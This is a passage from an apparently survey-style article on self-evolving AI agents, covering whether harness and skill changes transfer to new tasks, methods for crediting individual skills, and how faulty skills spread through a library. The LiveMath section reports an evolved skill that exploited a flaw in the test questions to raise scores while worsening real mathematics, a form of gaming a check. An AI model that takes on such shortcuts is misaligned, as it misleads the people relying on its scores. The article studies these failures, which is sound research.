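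The right-hand column favors parallel sampling because it counts a task as solved if any of that method's five attempts passes the tests, but scores harness evolution on a single attempt with its chosen harness. If any success in five attempts counts for both, harness evolution solves 79.0%, still slightly below parallel sampling's 82.0%. The revised harnesses therefore brought no clear benefit beyond that of repeated attempts. But parallel sampling needs five attempts at every future task, plus a test to choose among them, whereas an agent can keep using a better harness with one attempt per task. The comparison is therefore better evidence about where reported gains come from than about which method to use in practice.

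Wang and colleagues tested transfer by splitting the benchmark into 45 tasks for proposing changes, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after the changes. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed level and one lost 1.4. Doubling the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help either. These results make a large gain unlikely, but with only 34 test tasks the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also too few to choose the best of several harnesses reliably.

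Some edits made under harness scaling fit only one task. One specified which version of a proof tool to install before building a particular compiler, and another stored facts about the columns of one dataset. Harness evolution produced more general edits, such as reminders to write the output file early, but a group of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

### Long games

Wang and colleagues suspected that the harness matters too little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. So they turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, and to five long strategy and simulation games from the benchmark EdgeBench. In each game, they compared an agent that kept a fixed harness with one that revised its harness while playing, and gave both the same budget of actions or hours.

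Revising the harness raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80% each. The score depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as whether it succeeds, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person to complete a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. The average number of levels completed with Opus 4.8 rose less, from 4.5 to 6.2 out of 7.3. On EdgeBench, the relative gain averaged about 11%.

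In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols it had to compare. When it could save only written notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program to compare the symbols and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

These results show transfer from earlier to later levels of the same game. Later levels are harder, so a tool written on an early level has to keep working as the game changes. The results don't show that a harness transfers between games, because the agent revised and used each one within a single game.

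### AIDE²: a score hidden from the agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of transfer. Its system, AIDE², improves a research agent that repeatedly rewrites code to raise a score on problems such as training models and writing algorithms for programming contests.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on each problem and sees a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades the new version by running its final solutions on private data, and accepts it only if its average grade beats the current version's. This is the greedy rule applied to a score that the research agent can't see while it works, so a version that merely fits its solutions to the public data gets a poor grade. Every version has the same dollar budget, so it can't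 win by spending more.

In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had developed by hand over two years. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so they would have been accepted if the decision had been based on that score.

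The outer agent sees the private grades after every rewrite, so they serve as validation scores. The researchers therefore tested three versions on four benchmarks that the run had not used. Version 47 was the incumbent halfway through the run, and version 85 was the final version. The ranges show one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
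| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. Weather forecasting is the benchmark least like the problems used for selection, though it is a single task with three runs per agent. Versions 47 and 85 found a good solution in all three runs, while the starting agent found one in at most one run. The two changes accepted after version 47 raised the private grade but clearly improved results on only one of the four benchmarks.

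The gains probably carried over because the main changes would help on almost any long problem. The starting agent put its whole history into each prompt for a new idea. Version 85 uses short summaries instead, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Where a run has a spending limit, the savings pay for more attempts. Version 85 also keeps developing several approaches instead of always refining the best solution so far. However, one accepted rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed a choice in any of the test runs.

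The improvements also worked with other models, although AIDE² had selected them using Gemini 3 Flash. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with version 85 of the agent scored 1858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the starting agent scored 1796 on the same budget. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about as well with the starting agent as with version 85.

Another test used GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in training a model. The agent saw how fast a kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then checked it inside a real training run. Kernels from the starting agent crashed or lost more than half their speedup in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for version 85.

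Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether a better research agent is better at improving agents. They put version 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and Weco's own agent in charge of three more. The average final grades were almost equal, at 0.780 and 0.782. The runs led by version 47 came close to their final average after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, which may mean that version 47 finds improvements sooner. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent led only three runs.

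### A record score that meant little

A hidden or external score matters most when the visible score stops tracking it. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that retrained a 30-billion-parameter model for a public contest in solving logic puzzles. The system changed the model's weights rather than a harness, but it also had to choose which changes to keep. In each round, eight agents tried different training recipes, and another agent used the results to direct the next round.

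| Round | Internal score | Contest leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal score and the leaderboard score rose together until round 3, when the internal score jumped by nine points and the leaderboard score by one. Much of the jump came from equation puzzles, which had looked like the model's main weakness. When an agent then trained the model less on these puzzles, its internal score on them fell but its leaderboard score did not. For round 4, the system switched from trying to raise the internal score to trying to raise the leaderboard score. It would have kept the round 3 model if it had followed a greedy rule based on the internal score.

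The final score was one point below the best human entry. But the system read the leaderboard after every round, so the leaderboard served as a validation set and no test set remained. The campaign ran only once, and a gain of 0.01 could be noise, though the gap that opened in round 3 is much less likely to be.

### Stronger opponents

Games can test transfer between more similar tasks, such as from playing familiar opponents to playing stronger ones. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), models played chess, Go and Hex, a board game about connecting two sides. After each round of training games, the model revised the tools, strategies and notes it stored for later games. A revision had to be well formed and run without errors, but it didn't have to improve play. The researchers then measured play in separate games, some against opponents of the usual strength and some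 against stronger ones.

| Game and model | Usual opponents | Stronger opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Go, Claude Fable 5 | 20% → 80% | 0% → 50% |
| Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% → 77.5% | 28.1% → 78.1% |

The gain carried over in full in Hex and mostly in Go, though Fable 5 won only half of its 12 Go games against the stronger opponent. In chess, Fable 5's score against the usual opponents rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five rounds, but gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Fable 5 had written its own chess engine and improved it after particular mistakes, for example by adding a search for ways out of check. An engine like this can help against any opponent, unlike a note about how to beat a particular one.

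Other models gained little from the same opportunity. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 40% in Go to between 10% and 25% late in the run, and Claude Opus 5 dropped sharply in the last round after an error in making a tool. Checking validation scores might have caught both losses. GPT-5.6 Luna had saved material relevant to nearly every chess move but ignored it about 98% of the time. Whether a change helps on new tasks therefore depends partly on whether the agent uses it.

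Singh and colleagues also tested the models on NetHack, a long dungeon game. GPT-5.6 Sol had gained the most per dollar on the board games, but it got slightly worse at NetHack. Each model started fresh in each game, so the study can't show whether lessons from one game help in another.

### A different model or a different harness

How well a skill works depends on the model and harness it is used with. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in about 720,000 runs across nine benchmarks, four models and four harnesses. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the skills from training tasks, and all four models then received the same skills.

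A skill tuned for Qwen3.5-9B lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 62.0% to 13.6% on HotpotQA questions with the source passages supplied. A correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill, but the skill led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. Using a harness that prompted the model for a revision didn't fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about two points higher with the skill, so the failure would be hard to predict without running the skill on each model.

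A gain can nearly disappear when the harness changes. An 18-word skill telling Qwen3.5-9B to give the shortest possible answer added 66.2 points on SQuAD, a reading test, under a minimal harness. In a harness that already enforced short answers and asked again when the format was wrong, it added only 2.2 points. Even without the skill, the model had included the right answer 96% of the time, but in sentences too long for the scorer to accept.

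Evolved skills also often failed to beat the text they started from. Trace2Skill, a system that writes skills from records of past attempts, began with human-written instructions of 17 to 85 words. On five of seven benchmarks, its evolved version did no better than those instructions on a small validation set, so the system kept the original.

That validation rule made mistakes in both directions. On HotpotQA, it rejected an evolved skill that scored 0.50 on 20 tasks, against 0.55 for the original. But the rejected skill scored 11.6 points higher than the original on the 300 test questions in the version where the agent has to search for its sources.

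On LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, an evolved skill raised the validation score from 3 to 8 out of 10 and passed the acceptance rule. The skill exploited a flaw in the questions, which is that one answer option recurs and is correct whenever it appears. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 test questions with that option, but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71.

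A stricter statistical rule wouldn't have solved this problem, because accuracy over all 124 test questions rose from about 35% to 56%, far more than chance would produce. The skill passes even a fair test on unseen questions, because those questions share the flaw. Only questions from another source, or a breakdown like the one Jin and colleagues made, would show that the model had become worse at mathematics.

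### What separates the successes from the failures

Three conditions recur where gains carried over to new tasks: room for improvement, detailed feedback and a score hidden from the agent. None of these studies varied all three separately, so the pattern comes from comparing systems that also differ in other ways.

Changing the harness improves a low score only if the harness can supply what the model lacks. Qwen3.5-9B answered only 5.0% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. A skill built from the benchmark's training facts raised this to just 6.3%, because the model didn't know the other answers. When the model could request passages from the relevant sources, it reached 60.0%. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) reports much larger gains from coding agents that rewrote another agent. On held-out tasks from five benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 6.5 to 50 points, with the largest gain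 where the original agent had scored only 14.7%. LiveMath is one of the five, so if its questions have the same flaw, part of the gain there may also come from a shortcut.

Detailed feedback helps an agent find the cause of a failure, but large gains are possible without it. The long games provide such feedback throughout, while a failed command-line task may give only a verdict at the end. In Singh and colleagues' study, a chess engine rated every move the agent made, but the large gains came in Go and Hex, where the feedback was much simpler. The mix of successful and failed attempts an agent learns from may also matter. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) studied three systems that learned only from failed attempts, and found that they fixed those failures but did no better on unseen tasks.

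Hiding the score prevents an agent from fitting its work to that score, but LiveMath shows that hidden tasks from the same source can reward the same shortcut. Tasks from a different source are a harder test. *EvoGroup* (2026) describes a harness that gained 18.5 points on the benchmark where it evolved. On another benchmark, it gained 2.0 points with GPT-5.5 and lost some performance with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *TransHarness* (2026) also found that gains on the original tasks can become losses on a new benchmark.

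One remedy is to keep general lessons apart from local ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compared two systems by moving each one's evolved harness between two secure-programming benchmarks. The harness from an earlier system, Meta-Harness, scored below the unmodified agent in both directions, by 3.6 and 10.0 points. Harmony Harness loads only the parts it has marked as general on a new benchmark, and gained 14.2 and 23.3 points. Judging by the percentages, each test set seems to have only about 30 tasks, so the 3.6-point loss may be a single task.

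Another approach is to make the selection tasks more varied, as AIDE² did with its three families of problems. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every training batch from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work for all of them at once. Without such variety, a harness may still transfer to closely related work. In *VERSE* (2026), gains from repairing Python programs carried over to four other programming languages, but the harness remained specific to the kind of task it had evolved on.

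## Which change deserves the credit

A harness that improves on one benchmark and gets worse on another probably contains both helpful and harmful changes. To repair it, a developer has to know which change had which effect. Researchers call working this out credit assignment.

### Why credit is hard to assign

The effect of a change often shows up late. An agent might save a skill after one task and first use it thirty tasks later, after a dozen other changes to the agent. Changes also interact. A skill that reminds the agent to check its work may add nothing if another skill already triggers the same check.

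A skill may also have played no part in the result. Agents usually retrieve a few stored skills that seem relevant and put them in the prompt, but the model can ignore them. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) therefore treats retrieving a skill and using it as separate events.

Luck also makes it harder to assign credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) illustrates this with an artificial task of 100 steps, in which the agent's first action picks one of two branches. The reward depends on the agent's last action on one branch and on a coin toss near the start on the other. A method that credits every action in a successful run would credit all the later actions on the coin-toss branch, though none of them affected the reward.

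Methods also differ in what they credit. A method can credit or blame a single step in a run, such as a badly worded search. *Rep2Skill* (2026), for example, uses the model's internal representations to find the critical turns in a run, then revises skills based on those turns. A method can also credit a stored item, such as a skill, for how much it changes the agent's performance, or credit an edit for the difference between the old wording and the new. An edit can improve a skill without making it worth keeping. If a skill lowers the agent's score by five points and an edit reduces that loss to two, the edit gets credit for three points, but the agent would still score higher without the skill.

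### Asking a model what went wrong

A developer can give a model the record of a run and ask which part caused the result, much as GEPA does when it reflects on a prompt. TextGrad applies this idea to agents with several parts. In ordinary training, a gradient indicates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad replaces these numerical gradients with written criticism. A model criticises the final answer, then works backwards and writes advice for each part that helped produce it.

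This takes only a few model calls per run and can suggest a specific repair. But the diagnosis is a plausible account of one run, and it can easily place the fault in the part where the failure appeared. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent searches a long conversation and a second agent answers questions from what the first one finds. In three of four attempts at the same question, the second agent answered that the information wasn't mentioned. That was correct for the passages it had received, but the first agent had used a poor search query to find them.

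Their system, GRSE, runs each question four times with the same skills, and a model compares the four records before assigning credit. GRSE builds on *MASkills* (2026), in which a model judges each skill from a single run by imagining that run without it. Ma and colleagues tried both systems on a library where they had planted two helpful skills, three harmful ones and one irrelevant one. In the first round, GRSE gave positive credit to both helpful skills and negative credit to all three harmful ones. MASkills gave positive credit to two of the harmful skills and raised one of those scores further over the next two rounds.

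Answers produced with the library initially scored 60.6 for word overlap with the correct answers. GRSE raised the score to 66.9, about what the helpful skills achieve alone, while MASkills lowered it to 58.4. Ma and colleagues made this comparison only once. GRSE's repeated runs also used 1.6 to 2.9 times as many tokens as MASkills. The repeats mattered less without planted faults. In a separate comparison, also made only once, cutting the four runs to one lowered GRSE's average score by 0.8 points.

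### Counting successes and running comparisons

An agent can also track how often it succeeds when a given skill is in its prompt. This takes almost no extra work, because its ordinary tasks produce the records.

But the tally mixes a skill's effect with the difficulty of the tasks it appears in. Suppose an agent resolves 70% of customer requests overall but only 30% of disputed refunds, and a new skill raises the refund figure to 40%. Its 40% record is far below the agent's average, so a rule that removes skills with poor records would delete it. A useless skill that the agent retrieves for simple requests could have a record of 90%.

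Running the same tasks with and without the skill removes this bias, but it takes much more testing. For a library of 20 skills, a developer must test 21 versions of the agent, each on enough tasks to detect a difference of a few points. The result also depends on what else is in the library. If two skills both include an instruction to save the file, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless. If the developer then deletes both, the original failure would return.

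### The Shapley value of two skills

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Applied to an agent's skills, the method adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each addition changes the success rate. A skill's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all the orders.

Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks with no skills, 54% with skill A, 52% with skill B and 45% with both. Each skill looks useful alone. With two skills there are two orders:

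| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 54 − 50 = +4 | 45 − 54 = −9 |
| B, then A | 45 − 52 = −7 | 52 − 50 = +2 |
| Average | (4 − 7) / 2 = −1.5 | (−9 + 2) / 2 = −3.5 |

The two values add up to −5 points, the full drop from 50% to 45%. An agent could easily end up with such a pair. For instance, Self-Harness tests candidates separately against the incumbent and merges those that pass, so it could merge both A and B in the same round.

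The values divide the blame, but they don't show which skills to keep. Both values are negative, yet deleting both skills would return the score to 50%, while deleting only B would give 54%.

Small values are also hard to measure. With success rates near 50%, estimating A's value to within 1.5 points would take about 4,400 independent runs of each of the four versions, and the number of versions doubles with every added skill. The table compares the methods for a library of ten skills and 100 tasks.

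| Method | Agent runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model to diagnose each run | 100, plus the model calls | Blames the part where the failure appeared |
| Count successes when a skill was present | 100, from ordinary work | Credits a skill for easy tasks |
| Remove one skill at a time | 1,100 | Undervalues skills that duplicate each other |
| Calculate exact Shapley values | 102,400 | Averages away differences between combinations |

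Random sampling makes the last approach practical. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes ASSAY, which switches many skills on and off at once. For a library of 103 skills, it drew 12 random subsets, giving each skill a 40% chance of inclusion, and ran each subset on 15 tasks, for a total of only 180 runs. ASSAY estimates a skill's effect on a task as the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it, averaged over the other skills that happened to be present.

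For over 90% of the skills, the estimated effect varied by more than 40 points between tasks. The researchers conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. That variation alone is weak evidence for their conclusion. Each single-task estimate rests on about five runs with the skill and seven without, so its standard error can be as high as 29 points. Even a standard error of 12 points would typically produce a 40-point spread over 15 tasks by chance.

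Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the individual estimates lack statistical power, but they also checked whether the estimates were useful in practice. With GPT-5.1 on AppWorld, hiding the skills that ASSAY predicted would hurt on each task raised the success rate by 7.5 points. Hiding the skills with the best predicted effects instead lowered performance by 4.7 points. The estimates are therefore informative, though any one may be wrong.

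An average over all tasks can also hide a skill's effects. One skill required the agent to match names in a note to its contacts before requesting money. Its average effect was −3 points, but the estimates ranged from +50 points on tasks about shared expenses to −67 on tasks that involved only one app.

### Removing skills in groups

A skill can pass a test of the whole agent without contributing much. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such skills in the agent from *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which stores facts from long conversations. The agent's skills determine what it writes into memory, and it goes back to an earlier set of skills if an update lowers its performance.

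Zhao and colleagues removed each skill in turn and tested the agent on the same 314 questions. MemSkill had just accepted a skill for recording people's favourite activities because the agent's reward had risen by 0.6 points, but that skill contributed an estimated −0.5 points in the test. One of the agent's original skills, "insert", contributed 8.4 points. When the researchers also removed a skill for recording how facts relate to one another, insert's contribution fell to 1.8 points. The test is accurate only to about four points either way, so it can show that insert was useful but not whether the new skill was slightly harmful.

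More data would reduce that uncertainty, but Zhao and colleagues prove that a rise in the overall score can't rule out a harmful skill, even when the scores are exact. Suppose a new skill raises success from 50% to 54%, and an older skill, C, was present in both tests. Removing C might now lower success to 48% or raise it to 58%, and the two scores are consistent with either. The theorem applies to older skills like C; with exact scores, the rise from 50% to 54% correctly measures what the new skill adds to the current set.

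Their own acceptance rule, CASS, tests what happens when groups of skills are missing. It removes eight randomly chosen groups, one at a time, and divides the loss from each removal by the number of skills in the group. It then calculates

score = average loss per removed skill + 0.2 × overall reward,

and accepts a new set of skills only if this beats every earlier score. For the pair A and B, removing A gives a loss of −7 points, removing B gives −9, and removing both gives −5, or −2.5 per skill. The average is −6.2, so the score is −6.2 + 0.2 × 45 = 2.8. With A alone, it is 4 + 0.2 × 54 = 14.8. CASS would keep A and reject the pair.

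CASS tests combinations of skills, an idea taken from Shapley values, but it scores the whole set instead of assigning credit to each skill. This adds only about 5% to a 20-hour run, whereas useful estimates of the Shapley values would take hundreds of samples per skill. However, the formula can reject good skills. Suppose skill A raises success from 50% to 60%, and skill B adds two points with or without A. Adding B lowers the average loss from removing a skill from 10 points to 6, and the score falls from 22 to 18.4, so CASS would reject B even though the agent does better with it.

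In three runs with four proposals each, CASS accepted one of the 12 and MemSkill's rule accepted six. MemSkill's additions lowered its average score on three benchmarks by 1.4 points, though they raised the score on one of them. The agent with CASS beat MemSkill by one to three points on two conversation benchmarks graded by a model and on ALFWorld. Because CASS accepted so few proposals, a rule that stopped adding skills might have achieved much of that gain.

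A skill's credit can also change with the task. The insert skill's estimated contribution was −3.5 points on HotpotQA, although the uncertainty range included zero. Zhao and colleagues used a second method, which doesn't require correct answers, to hide skills that made the agent's stored memories match new questions less closely. The method hid insert in five of six trained sets, and hiding the chosen skills raised the HotpotQA score by 2.1 to 8.6 points.

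### A bad skill or the wrong skill?

Some failures come from giving the agent the wrong skill. If an agent receives the instructions for returns when a customer wants to buy a kettle, the fault lies in routing, the step that chooses a skill for each task. Rewriting the instructions could make them worse for customers who do want to return something.

Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMoSkill*, describe a system that treats these faults separately. The agent always receives one shared skill, and a router can add one specialist skill. After a failure, a stronger teacher model compares the agent's run with a successful run on the same task and chooses one of these diagnoses:

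| Diagnosis | What the system changes |
|---|---|
| No specialist skill covers this kind of task | It writes a new skill |
| Following a skill helped cause the failure | The skill's text |
| The skill leaves out a necessary action | The skill's text |
| The router picked an unsuitable skill | The description of when to use the skill |
| The agent acted correctly and still failed, or the cause is unclear | Nothing yet |

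The system collects the diagnoses for each part into written feedback, similar to TextGrad's, and usually drafts five revisions. It compares the best draft with the current version on the tasks that would use the skill, running each task three times.

EvoMoSkill also checks the measured gain against the agent's past results, in case the current version had an unlucky round. Suppose a specialist skill covers ten tasks, each run three times, for a total of 30 runs. The current version succeeds in 12 of them and the draft in 17, a gain of five. But if the current version has succeeded 60% of the time in the past, its expected total is 18, one more than the draft achieved. The system rejects the draft because its gains over both the measured and the expected totals have to reach a minimum. A draft must also show a gain in enough of the separate repetitions, avoid breaking tasks that used to succeed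 every time, and pass a check on validation tasks.

Across five benchmarks, EvoMoSkill raised the average scores of five models by 14.9 to 23.8 points compared with no skills, and beat the best rival method for each model by 4.0 to 6.8 points. Feng and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed on nine combinations of benchmark and model. Removing the check against past results lowered the score in eight of the nine, by an average of about 3.5 points.

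The evidence on routing is more mixed. Choosing a specialist at random lowered scores by about nine points on average, so the choice matters. But when the researchers took the finished system and restored each skill's original description of when to use it, scores fell by only about one point on average. When they never revised those descriptions during training, scores were about 5.5 points lower. These revisions may therefore help mainly by giving each skill suitable tasks to learn from, although the version trained without them also came from a separate training run.

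The diagnoses depended heavily on comparing runs of the same task. Scores fell by an average of 7.6 points when the teacher received only failures, and by 7.3 when it received successes and failures from unmatched tasks. These tests measure the final score, not how often the teacher correctly identified the faulty part. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong diagnosis can carry over into the skills.

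### Learning from delayed results

An agent can also learn which kinds of edit tend to help, without diagnosing each one. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the curator, to manage a skill library for a second model, which does the tasks and never changes. The two models work through a group of related tasks in order, starting with an empty library. After each task, the curator can add, rewrite or delete skills. Later tasks show whether these edits helped, so one reward is the success rate on the tasks after the first. Another, with equal weight, is the share of the curator's commands that work. Two much smaller rewards encourage a compact library and well-written skills.

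The curator goes through each group eight times, making different edits each time. Training then makes the edits from passes with above-average rewards more likely. Every edit in a pass gets the same credit. If the average reward is 0.5 and one pass gets 0.7, all its edits get +0.2, including any that did harm. Over many groups, harmful kinds of edit should turn up more often in low-reward passes, so the curator can learn to avoid them.

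The model Qwen3-8B completed 47.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with the trained one. When the curator was trained on unrelated tasks, success was only 57.3%, probably because a skill from one task then had fewer chances to affect the next. Training for ALFWorld took about three days on 16 H100 processors. The trained curator can edit a library without extra runs to assign credit, but a developer can't use it to find out how much a particular skill contributes.

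EASE credits edits more selectively by adding two filters during training. An edit gets credit only if the agent later retrieves the edited skill, or would have retrieved it without the edit. The agent's actions must also differ from those in runs without skills by more than such runs usually differ from each other. On ALFWorld, removing both filters lowered performance by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the model. Crediting the same proportion of edits at random did no better than crediting all of them, so the benefit came from which edits got credit. Xiong and Tan acknowledge that the filters are approximate. A different skill might have caused the change in behaviour, and the change might be for the worse.

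Xiong and Tan also measured the value of individual edits by undoing them and repeating the tasks. Averaged over three models, an edit by EASE's curator raised ALFWorld success by 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 for curators trained with SkillOS.

*CausalEvo* (2026) tested whether correct credit matters by shuffling the credits among candidate rules for a health agent. The agent answered 17 of 24 test cases correctly with the true credits and 15 with the shuffled ones. It also answered 15 correctly with no skill at all. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 25, so the test is too small to show whether correct credit helps.

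### Is it enough to test the whole agent?

Users care whether the agent works, and a test of the whole agent measures that directly. It also catches harmful combinations of changes, even when it doesn't show which change is responsible. The agent with skills A and B scores 45%, so a developer can reject the pair without knowing either skill's Shapley value. AIDE² improved its research agent this way, accepting or rejecting each complete version on its private grade. HGM assigns credit to whole versions based on their descendants, without identifying which edit helped.

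A score for the whole agent doesn't show what to repair or remove. On AppWorld's harder tasks, a library of skills that ACE wrote lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 52.5% to 49.9%. That result alone would have led a developer to discard the library. ASSAY reorganised it instead, and on about four-fifths of the tasks it also hid some of the skills, five or six on average. The success rate rose to 66.4%. Part of that gain came from five general procedures that the researchers wrote by hand, so credit assignment doesn't explain all of it.

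*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the outcome of a complete run doesn't establish which skill caused it. The system gives skills checklists of observable behaviour. If a run satisfies the checklists but fails, the checklists may be too lenient, and if a run succeeds without satisfying them, they may be too strict. The system uses these mismatches to choose which skills to revise, then tests each revised checklist against past runs before accepting it.

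A developer can therefore use rough estimates of credit to choose which changes to try, then test the whole agent to decide which to keep. A wrong diagnosis then usually wastes a test instead of making the agent worse. With two skills, the developer could skip the diagnosis, test all four combinations and keep only A. With 100 skills there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the developer needs some estimate of credit to choose which ones to test.

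## Whether a bad change can be removed later

A developer who finds a harmful skill can delete it, but other skills may already have copied its mistakes. If copied mistakes are rare or easy to find, an agent can accept new skills freely, judge them on real work and delete the bad ones. Otherwise, checking every skill before the agent uses it is better, even though the checks take time and will reject some good skills.

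### How an error spreads

Suppose an agent saves a skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control tool, and one of the skill's steps is wrong. Later, the agent writes a skill for merging branches while the old skill is in its context, and copies the wrong step into the new skill. Deleting the old skill doesn't remove the wrong step from the new one.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this kind of copying in agents that store past attempts and retrieve similar ones as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including any mistakes. An agent that plans a car's path succeeded 40.5% of the time with a fixed memory of 180 correct examples. Its success rate was 32.5% when it stored every attempt and 50.9% when it stored only attempts close to the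 correct path. The agent that stored everything also did worse from the start than a version whose stored outputs were replaced with correct ones, and the gap widened as they worked.

### A skill library that got worse

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, call the problem skill contamination. The term covers skills that are harmful on their own and skills that are harmful only in combination, like the pair in the Shapley example. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 into 50 for learning, 14 for checking skills and 25 for the final test. In each of five rounds, an agent running on the model Hy3 attempted every learning task three times and wrote skills from the records of its attempts. One version of the agent put every skill into its prompt, and another used only skills that had passed a series of checks.

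| Round | Skills, no checks | Success, no checks | Skills, with checks | Success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent scored 46%. The unchecked agent peaked in round 3 and finished only 2 points above its round 1 score. On the 17 hardest tasks, its score fell from 53% in round 2 to 35% in round 5.

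The researchers then deleted eight skills identified as sources of the trouble, and the score rose from 50% to 52%. They describe this as recovering 17% of the loss (2 of 12 points), but their unrounded figures give 14% (1.7 of 12.3 points). In one case, a skill for Git conflicts from round 3 had led to two more in round 4, for merging and rebasing branches. Both remained after the deletion, and the agent kept failing four of the seven Git-related test tasks. Removing the eight skills and everything derived from them recovered 6.7 points.

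These numbers are imprecise. A gain of 1.7 points is two or three of the 150 attempts, and the 95% interval for each round is about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues rely on the shape of the two curves, and argue that 50 tasks couldn't produce such a difference by chance. That claim is too strong, because each curve follows a single sequence of rounds, and one unlucky batch of skills can affect every round after it.

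### Verifier-as-Gatekeeper

The system that produced the right-hand columns is called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. Voyager's storage check covers only the task a skill was written for, while this system also looks for harm to other tasks. A new skill starts in a store that the agent can't see, and then goes through four steps:

1. Format check. A program confirms that the skill has all the required fields.
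2. Replay. The agent attempts the 14 checking tasks with and without the skill, which passes if the success rate doesn't fall.
3. Review. A model looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.
4. Joint selection. Starting from an empty set, the system repeatedly adds the skill that most improves the score on the 14 tasks, and stops when no remaining skill improves it.

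The researchers removed the steps one at a time to measure how much each contributed. The final score fell from 72% to 62% without the replay, 64% without joint selection, 68% without the review and 70% without the format check. Without joint selection, the agent had 58 skills instead of 37, and its lower score suggests that some skills conflicted.

The 72% was measured on the same 50 tasks that the agent learned from. On the 25 test tasks, Hy3 scored 44% with the checked skills and 32% with the hand-written ones, a difference of three tasks. The checked skills also raised the scores of four other models that had not helped write them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 8 to 16 points, or two to four tasks each.

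Shang and colleagues also tried both libraries on 200 tasks from another benchmark, each requiring a single shell command. The agent scored 57.5% with the hand-written skills, 65.5% with the 179 unchecked skills and 69.0% with the 37 checked ones. The unchecked library still helped on these short tasks, and the agent solved only seven more with the checked one.

The gatekeeper also has a weakness, because it uses the same 14 tasks in every round. A useless skill will pass the replay at least half the time, since a tie is enough. Joint selection then picks the best of up to 15 candidates on those tasks, so some skills are probably selected by luck. The checks also use more compute than the paper suggests. It counts only the review as needing a model call, but each replay runs the agent. At the token use reported for ordinary attempts, one pass through the 14 tasks takes roughly 12 million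 tokens.

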